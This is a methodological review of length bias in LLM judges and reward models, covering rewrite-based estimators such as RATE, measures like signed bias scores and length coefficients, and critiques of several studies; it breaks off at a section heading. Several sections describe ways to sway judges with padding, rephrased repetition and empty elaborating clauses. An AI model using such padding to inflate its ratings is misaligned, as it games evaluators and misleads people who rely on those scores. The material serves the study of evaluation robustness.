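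None of these checks can show whether a reader would find the two versions equally good, so Xu, Li and colleagues had six computer science graduate students rate edited answers against the originals. The scale ran from 1 (much worse) through 3 (equivalent) to 5 (much better), and three students rated each pair. The sample contained 250 pairs from the length edits, drawn from nine question sets ranging from school maths to biomedical research.

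| Quality rated | Mean rating | Ratings of 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency | 3.01 | 2.4% |
| Logical coherence | 2.98 | 3.6% |
| Completeness | 2.96 | 4.7% |
| Overall quality | 2.94 | 6.3% |

All four means are within 0.06 of 3 ("equivalent"), and none differs significantly from it. The lack of a significant difference would be weak evidence on its own, because a small or noisy sample would often give the same result, so Xu, Li and colleagues also ran an equivalence test. They chose a margin of 0.30 on either side of 3 in advance, and the test ruled out a mean outside it for all four qualities. The margin is fairly generous, since raters who found three answers in ten slightly worse and the rest equal would produce a mean right at its edge, but the observed means are much closer to 3.

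Some edits can be bad even when the average rating is good. For overall quality, the standard deviation of the ratings (averaged within each pair) was 0.55, which is surprisingly large when only 6.3% of ratings were below 3. With a mean of 2.94, these figures are consistent only if most of the low ratings were 1, or "much worse", so a few edits apparently failed badly. A researcher could find these pairs by reading them and drop them before showing any pairs to a judge.

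The result also has limits. Xu, Li and colleagues made both longer and shorter versions of each answer but don't specify how many of each were in the sample, so a slight gain in one group could offset a slight loss in the other. Computer science students may also not notice when a biomedical answer loses a detail. Because the edits were small, the result provides some assurance about adding a few phrases but very little about tripling an answer's length.

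### Comparing a rewrite with a rewrite of itself

When a model rewrites a human-written answer to make it longer, it tends to correct spelling, remove stray formatting codes and make the tone a little more formal, even when it keeps the facts the same. If a judge prefers the longer rewrite, the reason may be these changes rather than the length.

Reber and colleagues developed RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), which deals with this by rewriting twice. They have GPT-4o lengthen a short answer and then shorten the longer version, and they compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. Since GPT-4o wrote both, both should have its polish.

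To write this as a formula, let $y$ be the original answer and $R$ the reward that a reward model gives to an answer. Let $\text{Re}(y, 1)$ be a rewrite of $y$ that is longer and $\text{Re}(y, 0)$ a rewrite that is shorter. For each answer, the estimated effect of length is

$$\hat{\tau} = \begin{cases} R\big(\text{Re}(y,1)\big) - R\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0)\big) & \text{if the original is short} \\ R\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(\text{Re}(y,0)\big) & \text{if the original is long} \end{cases}$$

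In both cases, the difference is the reward of a long rewrite minus that of a short one. The average difference over all answers is the estimated effect of length on the reward. Researchers can also average the differences for short and long originals separately, because lengthening a short answer may have a different effect from shortening a long one.

Reber and colleagues prove that this average is correct under two assumptions. One is that the reward is a sum of two parts, $g(W, T) + h(S)$. Here $W$ is length, $T$ stands for things that rewriting leaves alone, such as the topic, and $S$ stands for details of style that rewriting may change. The other assumption is that GPT-4o's rewrites have the same mix of styles whether it is lengthening or shortening, and whether it starts from a human text or from its own. The expected style reward $\mathbb{E}[h(S')]$ is then the same for both rewrites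 and cancels:

$$\big(g(1,T) + \mathbb{E}[h(S')]\big) - \big(g(0,T) + \mathbb{E}[h(S')]\big) = g(1,T) - g(0,T)$$

If the researcher instead compares a longer rewrite with a short original, the result includes an extra term, $\mathbb{E}[h(S')] - h(S)$, which is the difference in the reward model's score due to GPT-4o's style replacing the original's.

#### A worked case

One of the paper's examples comes from ELI5, a collection of questions and answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The question is why shaking your arms and legs after stretching feels good. The reward model is ArmoRM, which anyone can download. The word counts exclude a link.

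| Version | Words | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71 | 0.11335 |
| Longer rewrite | 117 | 0.12670 |
| Shorter rewrite of the longer rewrite | 56 | 0.13770 |

Comparing the longer rewrite with the original gives 0.12670 − 0.11335 = +0.01335, which suggests that ArmoRM rewards length. RATE gives 0.12670 − 0.13770 = −0.01100, which suggests the opposite. The results probably differ because GPT-4o, while lengthening the answer, also fixed a garbled phrase in the original about nerves that resist a stretch "by opposing muscles to contract". The correction is also in the shorter rewrite, so RATE doesn't count it as an effect of length.

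In this example, the second rewrite is 15 words shorter than the original, so RATE compares texts that differ by 61 words, while the texts in the simple comparison differ by 46. RATE therefore estimates the effect of asking GPT-4o for a longer rather than a shorter answer, not the effect of adding a fixed number of words.

#### Results on ELI5 and film reviews

A single answer can't establish a general effect, because the method is only correct on average. Reber and colleagues report the rewards for eight ELI5 answers chosen at random. For all eight, comparing the original with one rewrite suggests that ArmoRM rewards length, and the mean effect is +0.019. With RATE, the mean is +0.002, and three of the eight effects are negative. Eight answers are too few to measure the effect precisely, but the direction of the correction fits the full ELI5 experiment, in which the two methods gave very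 different estimates.

The estimates also differed on IMDB film reviews. Many of those reviews contain raw codes for line breaks, which GPT-4o tends to remove when it changes the length. If the original is the long version, a reward model that gives lower scores to text with these codes will seem to be biased toward shorter text.

Reber and colleagues used the same reviews to test RATE in a case where they could be fairly confident of the right answer. They replaced the reward model with a program that scores how positive a review sounds, so length should have almost no effect on the scores. They selected about 9,000 reviews in different mixtures, from one in which half the positive reviews were long to one in which every positive review was long and every negative one short. The plain difference in average score between long and short reviews grew as the mixture became more lopsided, even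 though the program stayed the same, while RATE's estimate remained close to zero.

That is good evidence that RATE removes misleading correlations in the data, but weaker evidence that it removes every side effect of rewriting, because most changes of style would not affect a program that responds only to sentiment.

The assumption about style is the weakest part of the method. In another ELI5 example, the original asks "When was the last time you compared an Orc IRL to WoW?" GPT-4o's longer version spells out both abbreviations, and so does the shorter version GPT-4o made from it, so this change cancels out when the two are compared. But the longer version also has the stiff phrase "the last occasion on which you drew a comparison", which the shorter version turns back into plain English. RATE therefore counts the effect of that stiff phrase on the reward model's score as an effect of length.

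RATE is cheap enough to use widely, since both rounds of rewriting cost about $60 for 25,000 film reviews. Reber and colleagues tested it on reward models and on the sentiment program, but not on prompted judges. They explain that it can be adapted to pairwise comparison by showing the judge the two rewrites and never the original.

### Can any edit change length alone?

Strictly speaking, an answer's length can't be changed while its quality stays the same, because the extra words in a longer answer must repeat something, add something or change how the answer sounds. The effect depends on which words are chosen. Reber and colleagues accept a version of this point, noting that a different rewriting instruction changes a different attribute. One could therefore object that these experiments measure a judge's response to repetition, or to authoritative clauses, and that the evidence doesn't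 justify calling the result length bias.

A single edit can change more than an answer's length, but researchers can better isolate the effect of length by testing several edits with different faults on the same judge. Repeating sentences makes an answer clumsier, while adding empty clauses makes it sound more confident. If a judge prefers the longer version in both cases, neither clumsiness nor confidence can explain both results, and length is the simplest explanation. If it prefers only the version with empty clauses, their confident tone is the better explanation.

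Editing in both directions also helps. A judge that favours length should raise its score when a short answer is lengthened and lower it when a long answer is shortened, whereas a judge that rewards polished prose may raise its score both times. He et al. use this kind of test for explanations of a reward model's preferences, such as that it rewards a particular habit of phrasing. They add the feature to the lower-scoring answer and remove it from the higher-scoring one, and count the explanation as confirmed only if both rewards move as predicted. When GPT-4o proposed explanations for one reward model, 45.6% passed the addition test but only 35.6% passed both, so more than a fifth of those that passed the addition test failed the removal test.

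Similar results from different edits are weaker evidence when the edits share a flaw. Three expansions by the same rewriting model will all have its style, so a researcher should include at least one edit made by a script. Every kind of padding also makes an answer take longer to read, so if a judge scores all the padded answers lower, testing more kinds won't show whether it is biased or rewarding concision.

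## How is the size of the effect calculated?

After a judge has assessed short and long versions of the same answers, a researcher has to reduce its verdicts or scores to a single number. Researchers use at least six measures. Some show whether the judge favours longer or shorter text, while others show only that length made a difference.

### Counting wins

Suppose that a judge compares 50 pairs, each made up of a short and a long version of one answer. With invented counts, the longer version wins 30 times, the shorter wins 10 times, and the judge calls 10 ties. The signed bias score is

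$$b = \frac{n_{\text{long}} - n_{\text{short}}}{n} = \frac{30 - 10}{50} = +0.40$$

The score runs from −1 to +1, and its sign shows which version the judge preferred. A score of 0 can mean that the judge called 50 ties or that each version won 25 times.

The failure rate is the share of comparisons that the padded version wins:

$$f = \frac{n_{\text{long}}}{n} = \frac{30}{50} = 0.60$$

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026), a test of judges in four languages, uses this failure rate for repetition padding. KC assumes that repeated sentences make an answer worse, so it makes sense to call every win for the padded version a failure. But the rate may not show which length a judge prefers. A judge with a failure rate of 0.30 leans towards longer text if it calls the other 70% of pairs ties, but towards shorter text if it picks the shorter version in all of them.

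KC also combines the failure rate $f$ with other measures into an overall reliability score, which includes the factor $1 - 0.7\max(0,\, 2f - 1)$. This factor lowers the score only if the padded version wins more than half the time. The judge that KC tested chose the padded version in at most 25% of comparisons in each language, so this factor did not lower its score.

### What 50 pairs can show

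To see how precise the signed bias score is, count each pair as +1 if the longer version wins, −1 if the shorter wins and 0 for a tie. An approximate 95% interval is then

$$b \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{(n_{\text{long}} + n_{\text{short}})/n - b^2}{n}} = 0.40 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.80 - 0.16}{50}} = 0.40 \pm 0.22$$

The interval runs from about 0.18 to 0.62. It excludes zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the judge's preference, but the preference could be weak or strong.

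A score of −0.12 from 50 pairs is much less informative. If the longer version wins 17 times, the shorter version wins 23 times and 10 pairs tie, the interval runs from −0.37 to +0.13. The judge might mildly favour shorter text, mildly favour longer text or have no preference. With the same proportions, a researcher would need about 210 pairs for the interval to exclude zero.

The number of ties affects how to interpret the score. If the shorter version won 6 times, the longer version never won and the judge called 44 ties, the score would again be −0.12. With a judge that had no preference, all six wins would go to the same side only about 3% of the time, so this result would be some evidence of a preference for shorter text.

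The interval also assumes that the pairs are independent. KC has 40 verdicts on padding for each language, but they come from only ten answers, each padded at two settings and shown in two orders. Treating them as 40 separate pieces of evidence would make the result look more certain than it is. A safer method is to average the verdicts for each answer and calculate the interval from the ten averages.

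### Counting changed verdicts

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, have a judge compare two answers of different quality, then lengthen one of them and ask again. The robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same:

$$RR = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[y_i = \hat{y}_i]$$

Here $y_i$ is the judge's verdict on the original pair and $\hat{y}_i$ is its verdict after the edit. The bracketed term is 1 if the two verdicts match and 0 otherwise.

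Some verdicts would change even without an edit, because a judge's output can vary from run to run. Ye and colleagues therefore also repeat the original comparison and calculate a consistency rate in the same way. With GLM-4 as the judge, the robustness rate was 0.887 and the consistency rate was 0.970. This means that 11.3% of verdicts changed after the lengthening and 3.0% changed when the answers stayed the same, so lengthening accounts for roughly 8 of the 11.3 percentage points.

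The robustness rate does not show the direction of the bias. If one judge switches to the longer answer in 10 of 100 pairs and another switches away from it in 10, both have a rate of 0.90. This matters because Ye and colleagues found that some judges disliked very wordy answers while others favoured longer ones. Reporting the two kinds of switch separately would solve the problem. Another solution would be to lengthen only answers that lost the original comparison, since any switch must then favour the longer answer.

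### Measuring a change in score

In pointwise scoring, the simplest measure is the average change in score. If $s_i$ is the score of an original answer and $s'_i$ the score of its longer version, the mean score shift and Cohen's $d$ are

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s'_i - s_i), \qquad d = \frac{\Delta}{SD}$$

where $SD$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. Suppose that lengthening 100 answers raises 30 scores by one point, lowers 10 by one point and leaves 60 unchanged. The mean shift is +0.20. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, $d$ is 0.13. Both measures show direction, but as averages they can hide opposite reactions to different answers.

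Dividing the average change in score by the standard deviation, which gives $d$, helps compare judges that use the scale differently. Xu, Li and colleagues made several kinds of unfavourable edit, including notes that other reviewers disliked an answer, and pooled the results. The average score fell by 0.853 points with Llama-3.1-8B as judge and by 0.360 with GPT-4.1, so Llama's shift was 2.4 times as large. Measured by $d$, the shifts were −0.580 and −0.346, so Llama's was only 1.7 times as large, because GPT-4.1's scores varied less.

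Researchers calculate $d$ in more than one way. Some divide by the standard deviation of the scores, and others by the standard deviation of the changes. In the invented example, the changes have a standard deviation of 0.6, so the second method gives 0.33 instead of 0.13. A reported $d$ is hard to interpret unless the researchers say which standard deviation they used.

Scores, like verdicts, can change for reasons unrelated to the edit. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), a study of judges that assess edited images, compares each shift with the changes caused by a sham edit and by asking the judge again. For ratings of editing quality, 34 of 55 results exceeded both. The paper notes that a shift can be consistent in direction without being larger than this noise. Such a shift could still affect a ranking based on thousands of answers, but would barely change the score of any one answer.

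### Comparing accuracy

If one answer in each pair is known to be better, a researcher can compare the judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer with its accuracy when the better answer is shorter:

$$LB = \text{Acc}_{\text{better is longer}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{better is shorter}}$$

This is Saito and colleagues' difference in disagreement rates, rewritten in terms of accuracy, and its sign gives the direction of the preference. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* calculates it from existing answers, so the difference can include the effects of other properties that vary with length.

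The same study calculated a similar gap based on which answer was more informative. For GPT-4o on one benchmark, that gap was 59.0 percentage points, and still 44.6 after the researchers equalized the answers' lengths. A judge that rewards informative answers could therefore appear to have a large length bias.

A perturbation experiment can use the same measure with better control. Suppose a judge sees 100 questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. It picks the right answer 90 times when that answer is padded, and 70 times when the wrong answer is padded instead. The gap is +0.20, and differences in the questions can't explain it because both conditions use the same questions.

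### The length coefficient

The length coefficient $c$ measures the effect in log-odds. The odds are the number of wins for the longer version divided by the number for the shorter. For pairs with equal content, and ignoring position,

$$c = \ln\frac{n_{\text{long}}}{n_{\text{short}}} = \ln\frac{30}{10} = 1.10$$

The approximate 95% interval is $1.10 \pm 1.96\sqrt{1/30 + 1/10}$, or 0.38 to 1.81. A positive coefficient means the judge favours longer text. The formula doesn't work if one version wins every time, because the estimate is then infinite. Xu, Zeng and colleagues proved that the verdicts alone can't determine $c$ when the answers don't share the same content.

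A log-odds coefficient doesn't depend on how close the two answers are in quality, as long as length adds the same amount to the log-odds in every comparison. Suppose the coefficient $c$ is 1. If the answers are equally good, the longer one wins 73% of the time instead of 50%, which gives a signed bias score of +0.46. If the longer one is much worse, with a quality disadvantage of 4 in log-odds, its chance of winning rises only from 1.8% to 4.7%. About 97% of verdicts would then stay the same, apart from random variation. Equally biased judges could therefore produce a reassuring robustness rate of 0.97 or an alarming signed score of +0.46, depending on the quality gap between the answers they compare.

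### What happens to ties

Each measure also treats ties differently.

| Measure | Shows direction? | Effect of a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Signed bias score | Yes | Adds 0, which pulls the score towards zero |
| Failure rate | Not reliably | Counts as a pair the padded version did not win |
| Robustness rate | No | A switch to or from a tie counts as a full change |
| Mean score shift and $d$ | Yes | No ties, but an unchanged score adds 0 |
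| Accuracy gap | Yes | Counts as a wrong verdict |
| Length coefficient | Yes | The basic model has no ties, so researchers drop them or force a choice |

The same study can treat ties in two ways. KC keeps them in the total when calculating the failure rate but drops them when calculating accuracy. If the longer version wins 30 comparisons and the shorter wins 10, the length coefficient is 1.10 whether there are 10 ties or 60, but the signed bias score falls from +0.40 with 10 ties to +0.20 with 60.

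Judges also differ in how often they call ties. In the revised version of Soumik's paper, Claude Sonnet 4 called ties in 24% of 400 ordinary comparisons, while the other four judges did so in 3% or 4%. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, Claude's share fell to 4%. The signed bias score could therefore change because a judge calls more or fewer ties, even if it chooses the longer answer just as often when it picks a winner.

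### Order swaps and a scoring error

If the longer version always comes first, a judge that ignores length but picks the first answer 70% of the time would score +0.40, the same as the judge in the first example. With the order reversed, it would score −0.40, and averaging the two scores would give the correct result, zero.

The next table gives invented counts for a judge that sees 50 pairs in both orders.

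| Order | Longer wins | Shorter wins | Ties | Signed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer version first | 34 | 8 | 8 | +0.52 |
| Longer version second | 26 | 12 | 12 | +0.28 |
| Both orders | 60 | 20 | 20 | +0.40 |

The average across the two orders, +0.40, is the length preference, and half the difference between them, 0.12, is the position effect. The interval should still be based on 50 pairs rather than 100 verdicts, since both verdicts on a pair compare the same answers.

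Soumik's experiment shows how easily position and length can get mixed up. Each of its 50 pairs had the original answer in slot B and a model's attempt to expand it in slot A. In the first version of the paper (April 2026), Soumik subtracted B's share of wins from A's and treated the result as a preference for longer text. But in 16 of the pairs, the "expansion" was shorter than the original, so a judge that picked the longer answer was counted as preferring the shorter one.

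The first version concluded that all five judges preferred shorter answers. In a revision, Soumik identified the longer answer in each pair by counting tokens, the units of text a model processes. Three judges now appeared to favour longer answers, and the other two had scores close to zero.

The two sets of scores also make it possible to separate the 34 real expansions from the 16 failed ones. Let $P$ be the number of wins for slot A minus the number for slot B among the 34, and $Q$ the same difference among the 16. The original score is $(P + Q)/50$ and the corrected score is $(P - Q)/50$. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, these were −0.24 and +0.40, so

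$$P + Q = -12, \qquad P - Q = 20, \qquad P = 4, \qquad Q = -16$$

Gemini chose the longer text in all 16 failed expansions. In the 34 successful expansions, it chose the longer version only four more times than the shorter one, for a score of +0.12, which is compatible with zero. Most of the corrected score of +0.40 therefore comes from the failed expansions.

Claude Sonnet 4's original score was −0.76 and its corrected score was −0.12. The same calculation gives −0.65 for the real expansions, while the longer text again won all 16 of the other comparisons. The nearly neutral corrected score could therefore reflect a strong bias against padding, offset by the rejection of 16 failed rewrites.

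This analysis assumes that Soumik rescored the same verdicts. The calculation gives possible whole numbers for all five judges, which supports the assumption but doesn't prove it. Some of the paper's other results changed between versions.

If the assumption holds, the correction fixed the scoring but left the pairs themselves unchanged. A model that returns a shorter text when told to expand an answer may have dropped content or stopped partway, in which case the judges were right to prefer the original. Leaving out the 16 pairs, or reporting them separately, would have given a clearer result. All 50 length pairs also had the original in slot B. Soumik added reversed copies of the formatting pairs, but not of the length pairs.

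### Why results from different studies don't line up

Two correctly calculated signed bias scores may still not be comparable, because the edits may add different amounts of text. Xu, Li and colleagues lengthened answers slightly, while Soumik's expansions raised the average from 64 words to 178. A larger effect in the second study could simply reflect the larger edit. Dividing each effect by the number of added words wouldn't solve this, since a judge may reward the first twenty extra words and penalize the next hundred. Measuring how the effect changes with length requires tests at several lengths.

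The unit of the length coefficient $c$ can vary even within a study. In most of Xu, Zeng and colleagues' experiments, $c$ is the effect of adding an empty clause to every statement in an answer. In their analysis of SummEval, a set of news summaries, it is the effect of one standard deviation in word count, so the value of +0.79 there can't be compared with the coefficients for added clauses.

Measures of position bias also give different numbers for the same judge. If a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 70% of the time, the measure that Norman and colleagues use gives 0.20, the distance from an even split. KC's measure gives 0.40, because it subtracts an answer's win rate in second place (30%) from its win rate in first place (70%).

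Norman and colleagues also contrast their length correlations, all below 0.011, with earlier reports that length explained 20–40% of the variance in verdicts. The share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.011 corresponds to about 0.01%. The difference is therefore even larger than a direct comparison of 0.011 with 20–40% suggests, though the studies used different answers.

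Reports of pairwise tests can be compared if they give the number of wins for the longer version, wins for the shorter version and ties, separately for each order. Readers can then calculate the signed bias score, the failure rate and the length coefficient themselves. Reports of pointwise scoring need the mean shift, the standard deviation of the scores and the standard deviation of the changes. Both kinds of report also need an interval, the number of independent answers behind it, and the results of repeating the test without an edit.

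Researchers should also describe the edit precisely, including the rewriting prompt and the range of lengths before and after, not just the averages. They should state how they checked quality, whether the judge could call a tie, and which prompt, settings and exact model version they used. Soumik accessed GPT-4o under a general name that doesn't identify a fixed version, so a later run of the same test might use a different model.

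## Do judges reward text that only repeats itself?

In the first well-known test of length bias, two of the three judges rewarded answers that were lengthened only by repetition. Most judges in later tests did not, though those tests were small and covered only a few models.

### The repetitive list attack

Zheng and colleagues ran the first test in 2023 on 23 answers to MT-Bench questions that contained a numbered list. They asked GPT-4 to rephrase each list without adding information, then placed the rephrased list before the original, so a five-item list became ten items long. The judge compared the new answer with the old one and failed if it rated the new one better.

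| Judge | Failures | Failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 21 of 23 | 91.3% | 72–99% |
| GPT-3.5 | 21 of 23 | 91.3% | 72–99% |
| GPT-4 | 2 of 23 | 8.7% | 1–28% |

With only 23 answers, the rates are imprecise, but the gap between GPT-4 and the other two judges is far too large to be chance. GPT-4 had the lowest rate even though it wrote the rephrased lists, and any preference for its own wording would have raised that rate.

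As a control, Zheng and colleagues showed the judges pairs of identical answers, and all three always called a tie. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 could therefore recognise an exact duplicate, but they usually rewarded an answer that repeated itself in different words. They may have treated ten items as more detailed than five.

Position bias could account for some of the failures. In a separate test in the same paper, Claude-v1 picked whichever of two similar answers came first in 75% of pairs, and GPT-3.5 did so in 50%. The description of the list attack doesn't mention swapping the order of the answers. If the lengthened answer always came first, Claude-v1 might have chosen it most of the time even if it had no preference for length.

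All three judges are now several generations old, so the rates say little about current models.

### Repeating sentences by rule

KC's June 2026 test uses a script instead of a language model to copy sentences from an answer and add them to the end. The original always counts as the better answer.

The only judge was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that KC ran in compressed form on an Apple computer. The table gives its verdicts on 20 padded pairs per language (ten answers at two padding levels), with each pair shown in both orders.

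| Language | Padded version won | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | 3 of 40 | 7.5% |
| Hindi | 10 of 40 | 25.0% |
| Arabic | 7 of 40 | 17.5% |
| Swahili | 7 of 40 | 17.5% |

These low rates probably reflect a preference for the original rather than many ties. The test includes four other kinds of edit, such as cutting sentences or changing numbers, and has 200 verdicts per language in total. KC drops ties when calculating accuracy, so the four accuracies (81.5%, 83.5%, 77.0% and 66.0%) would be unlikely to all be exact multiples of 1/200 if the judge had called more than a few ties. If it called none, the signed bias score for padding is −0.85 in English, −0.50 in Hindi and −0.65 in Arabic and Swahili, a clear preference for the shorter version in every language.

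The same assumption shows what happened when the order changed. In English, the judge was right in 163 of 200 verdicts and gave the same verdict in both orders for 63 of 100 pairs. Each of the other 37 pairs contributes one right verdict. If $a$ is the number of pairs the judge got right in both orders, then

$$2a + 37 = 163, \qquad a = 63$$

The judge was therefore right in all 63 consistent English pairs and all 67 consistent Hindi pairs. Padded text never won in both orders in either language, so Zheng and colleagues' rule for order swaps would count each of its wins as a tie.

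The higher rate in Hindi is better described as an effect of position than as a sign that redundant text sways the judge more easily there, which is KC's reading. Position decided the verdict in 10 of the 20 padded pairs in Hindi and 3 of the 20 in English. Even this difference is uncertain, because the 40 verdicts in each language are not independent, and a gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time even if they were.

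It is also unclear how much text the script added. For a padding level $s$, the paper gives the number of repeated sentences as $\lceil s(0.5+s)\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. The two levels, 0.3 and 0.6, give 0.24 and 0.66, which both round up to one sentence. If the first $s$ should have been the number of sentences in the answer, a ten-sentence answer would gain 8 sentences at the lower level and 11 at the higher. Adding one repeated sentence tests a judge quite differently from roughly doubling the answer's length. KC reports a single rate for both levels, so the results don't show whether more repetition changed the verdicts.

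### Filler and elaboration with the same judge

A judge that rejects repetition may still reward other kinds of padding. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (July 2026) tested this with pairs of answers that had equal content. GPT-4o-mini preferred the elaborated answer in 100% of the pairs that differed in length, and the answer with headings, bullet points or similar formatting in 100% of the pairs that differed in format. But it was less likely to choose an answer padded with obvious filler. Xu and colleagues conclude that the bias is about "apparent substance, not raw length", so their model of the judge records whether an answer is elaborated instead of counting its words.

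A judge that favoured the higher word count would have rewarded both the filler and the elaboration. But the evidence for the filler result is limited, because Xu and colleagues report its direction without a rate and name only GPT-4o-mini as a judge when describing the test. The preference against filler could be narrow, which would be much less striking than the 100% preference for elaboration. Soumik also found that not all judges reward elaboration.

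### Desirability and information mass

Hu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, propose an explanation for why some longer answers win and others lose. They divide the quality of an answer, as a particular judge perceives it, into two parts:

$$Q_e(z \mid x) \propto D_e(z \mid x) + H_e(z \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the instruction, $z$ is the answer and $e$ is the judge, which may be a person or a model. Desirability, $D$, is the probability that the judge will accept the answer. It depends on properties such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and by definition not on length. Information mass, $H$, is the amount of information in the answer. On this account, length affects the win rate mainly because longer answers tend to contain more information.

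An earlier version of the paper, *Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation* (2024), describes the experiments in detail. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo answer AlpacaEval's 805 instructions in different ways, and used the same model to judge each set of answers against its ordinary ones.

Hu and colleagues pasted each ordinary answer three times in a row to change its length without changing its information. These tripled answers won less than 50% of the time. They attribute the loss to lower desirability, since a text that starts over twice is plainly defective.

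They also tried to keep length constant while making the content worse. One prompt asked for trivial information, unrelated details and tangential anecdotes. The resulting answers were about as long as the ordinary ones but won much less than half the time. Answers of similar length that were biased, contradictory, illogical or offensive also won much less than half the time, while answers written to be especially logical won more than half.

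These results are good evidence that GPT-4 Turbo did more than count words. Llama 3 70B gave similar results, but the tripled answers won far more often when the smaller Llama 3 8B was the judge. Hu and colleagues infer that length bias is stronger in weaker models. The even smaller Qwen2.5-7B mostly rejected KC's padding, but it may have seen only one repeated sentence at a time, so its results are hard to compare with Llama 3 8B's.

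#### More detail, with and without more length

Hu and colleagues varied information mass by asking for answers limited to "the most crucial points" and for answers that covered all relevant aspects thoroughly. In a third prompt, they asked for detail, relevance and logic, to raise desirability as well. They recruited 25 people who work with language models and assigned five to judge the same comparisons in each part of the dataset.

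They then repeated the comparisons against reference answers of similar length. They had GPT-4 Turbo write five new sets of references, each within a 200-word range of lengths, and matched every answer with a reference from its own range.

| Answers | GPT-4, ordinary references | People, ordinary references | GPT-4, similar length | People, similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 15.96% | 10.81% | 28.44% | 29.56% |
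| Detailed | 65.83% | 61.61% | 57.81% | 58.88% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 70.16% | 66.70% | 55.36% | 56.02% |

When GPT-4 judged answers against the ordinary references, the win rate was 49.9 percentage points higher for detailed answers than for concise ones. When people judged them, the difference was 50.8 points. This experiment therefore shows no excess preference for length in GPT-4 relative to human preference. The result was similar when other models wrote the answers. With Llama 3 70B's answers, the difference was 39.7 points for GPT-4 and 40.5 for people. With Qwen1.5 72B's, it was 29.5 points for GPT-4 and 36.3 for people.

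Detailed answers still won about 58% of the time against references of similar length, which suggests that their content was better too. But the comparison doesn't remove length completely, because a 200-word range is wide enough for a concise answer of 40 words to be compared with a reference of 180. The new references were also written to a word limit, which could have made them better or worse than the ordinary ones.

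### Does the measure capture information?

Everything in this account depends on what counts as information. Hu and colleagues measure it with conditional entropy, which in general is the uncertainty that remains about one thing (here the answer) when another (the instruction) is known. For the calculation, they cite von Neumann's entropy and earlier work that applies it to language models. That approach represents a text as a matrix and calculates

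$$H = -\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i$$

The values $\lambda_i$ sum to 1 and measure how the text's representation is spread over independent directions. A wider spread gives a higher entropy.

As a simplified example, suppose an answer makes two unrelated statements, each represented by its own direction. Each $\lambda$ is 1/2, and the entropy is $\ln 2 = 0.69$. Pasting the answer three times changes neither value. Adding a third statement in a new direction to the original answer makes each $\lambda$ 1/3 and raises the entropy to $\ln 3 = 1.10$, whether the statement is a useful fact, a falsehood or an empty remark about the importance of the topic.

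A measure of this kind can therefore detect copying, at least roughly, but it counts new wording as new information, so it cannot distinguish text that adds substance from text that only appears to.

The reference sets written to different lengths provide another test, because GPT-4 also judged them against the ordinary answers.

| Requested length | Average words | Entropy per answer | Win rate |
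|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | 364 | 0.569 | 50.0% |
| 0–200 words | 146 | 0.506 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 words | 355 | 0.576 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 words | 541 | 0.605 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 words | 708 | 0.622 | 71.2% |
| 800–1,000 words | 913 | 0.635 | 67.0% |

Up to about 700 words, length, entropy and win rate nearly always rise together, so we can't tell from the figures whether GPT-4 was responding to information or to length. The one exception is the 200–400 set, which has slightly fewer words than the ordinary answers but higher entropy. If entropy drove the verdicts, that set should have won more than half the time, but it won 47.3%. With 805 questions, though, a gap of under three points from 50% could easily be chance.

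In the longest set, entropy rises again but the win rate falls. Hu and colleagues attribute the fall to excessive length, which they say can reduce desirability, for example by making an answer less consistent. That is plausible, but they do not measure desirability separately. They define it as the probability that the judge accepts the answer, which is close to the outcome they want to explain. Without an independent measure, they can attribute any win for longer text to more information and any loss to lower desirability.

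#### Repetition and elaboration as tests

If the account is right, an answer padded with exact repetition should lose, because its desirability falls while its information stays the same. GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts on the tripled answers fit this prediction, as do most of Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts on repeated sentences. Llama 3 8B's verdicts fit less well. Hu and colleagues' definition allows information to vary with the judge, but they measure it as entropy, which is the same for the copies whichever model judges them. Measured entropy therefore can't explain why Llama 3 8B rated the copies more favorably than GPT-4 did.

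The account's prediction for elaborated answers depends on whether information means facts or entropy. If it means facts, an elaborated answer has no more information than the terse original, so the judge should call a tie or prefer the original. In Xu and colleagues' test, GPT-4o-mini preferred the elaborated answer. If information means entropy, the added wording would probably raise it, so the account predicts that the elaborated answer wins. But then "information mass" includes wording that only sounds informative, and a judge that rewards such wording is showing the bias the account was meant to explain. Obvious filler also adds wording, so its failure must again come from lower desirability.

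In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, the task was to decide whether a tweet calling someone an idiot was offensive. GPT-4 chose a long, redundant answer, while people preferred a concise one. Hu and colleagues explain that the extra length increased the answer's information mass and so inflated its perceived quality. But in their test with tripled answers, they assume that redundancy adds no information. These claims are consistent only if repeating a point in new words adds information and copying it exactly doesn't.

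That distinction matches the verdicts of Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5, which called identical answers a tie but rewarded a rephrased list. It doesn't explain why GPT-4 rejected the same lists. A sharper test would compare two answers of equal length and entropy, one lengthened with new facts and the other with empty clauses. A judge that responds to facts should prefer the first, while one that responds only to what the entropy measures should show no preference.

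## Which judge models prefer an elaborated version of the same answer?

Most judges reject text that only repeats itself, but elaboration is harder to dismiss because each added sentence reads like part of an explanation. Two experiments from 2026 compare judges on elaborated text. Soumik tested five judges on whole answers that a model had expanded, and Xu and colleagues tested fifteen judges on lists of statements with empty clauses attached.

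### Expanded and truncated answers

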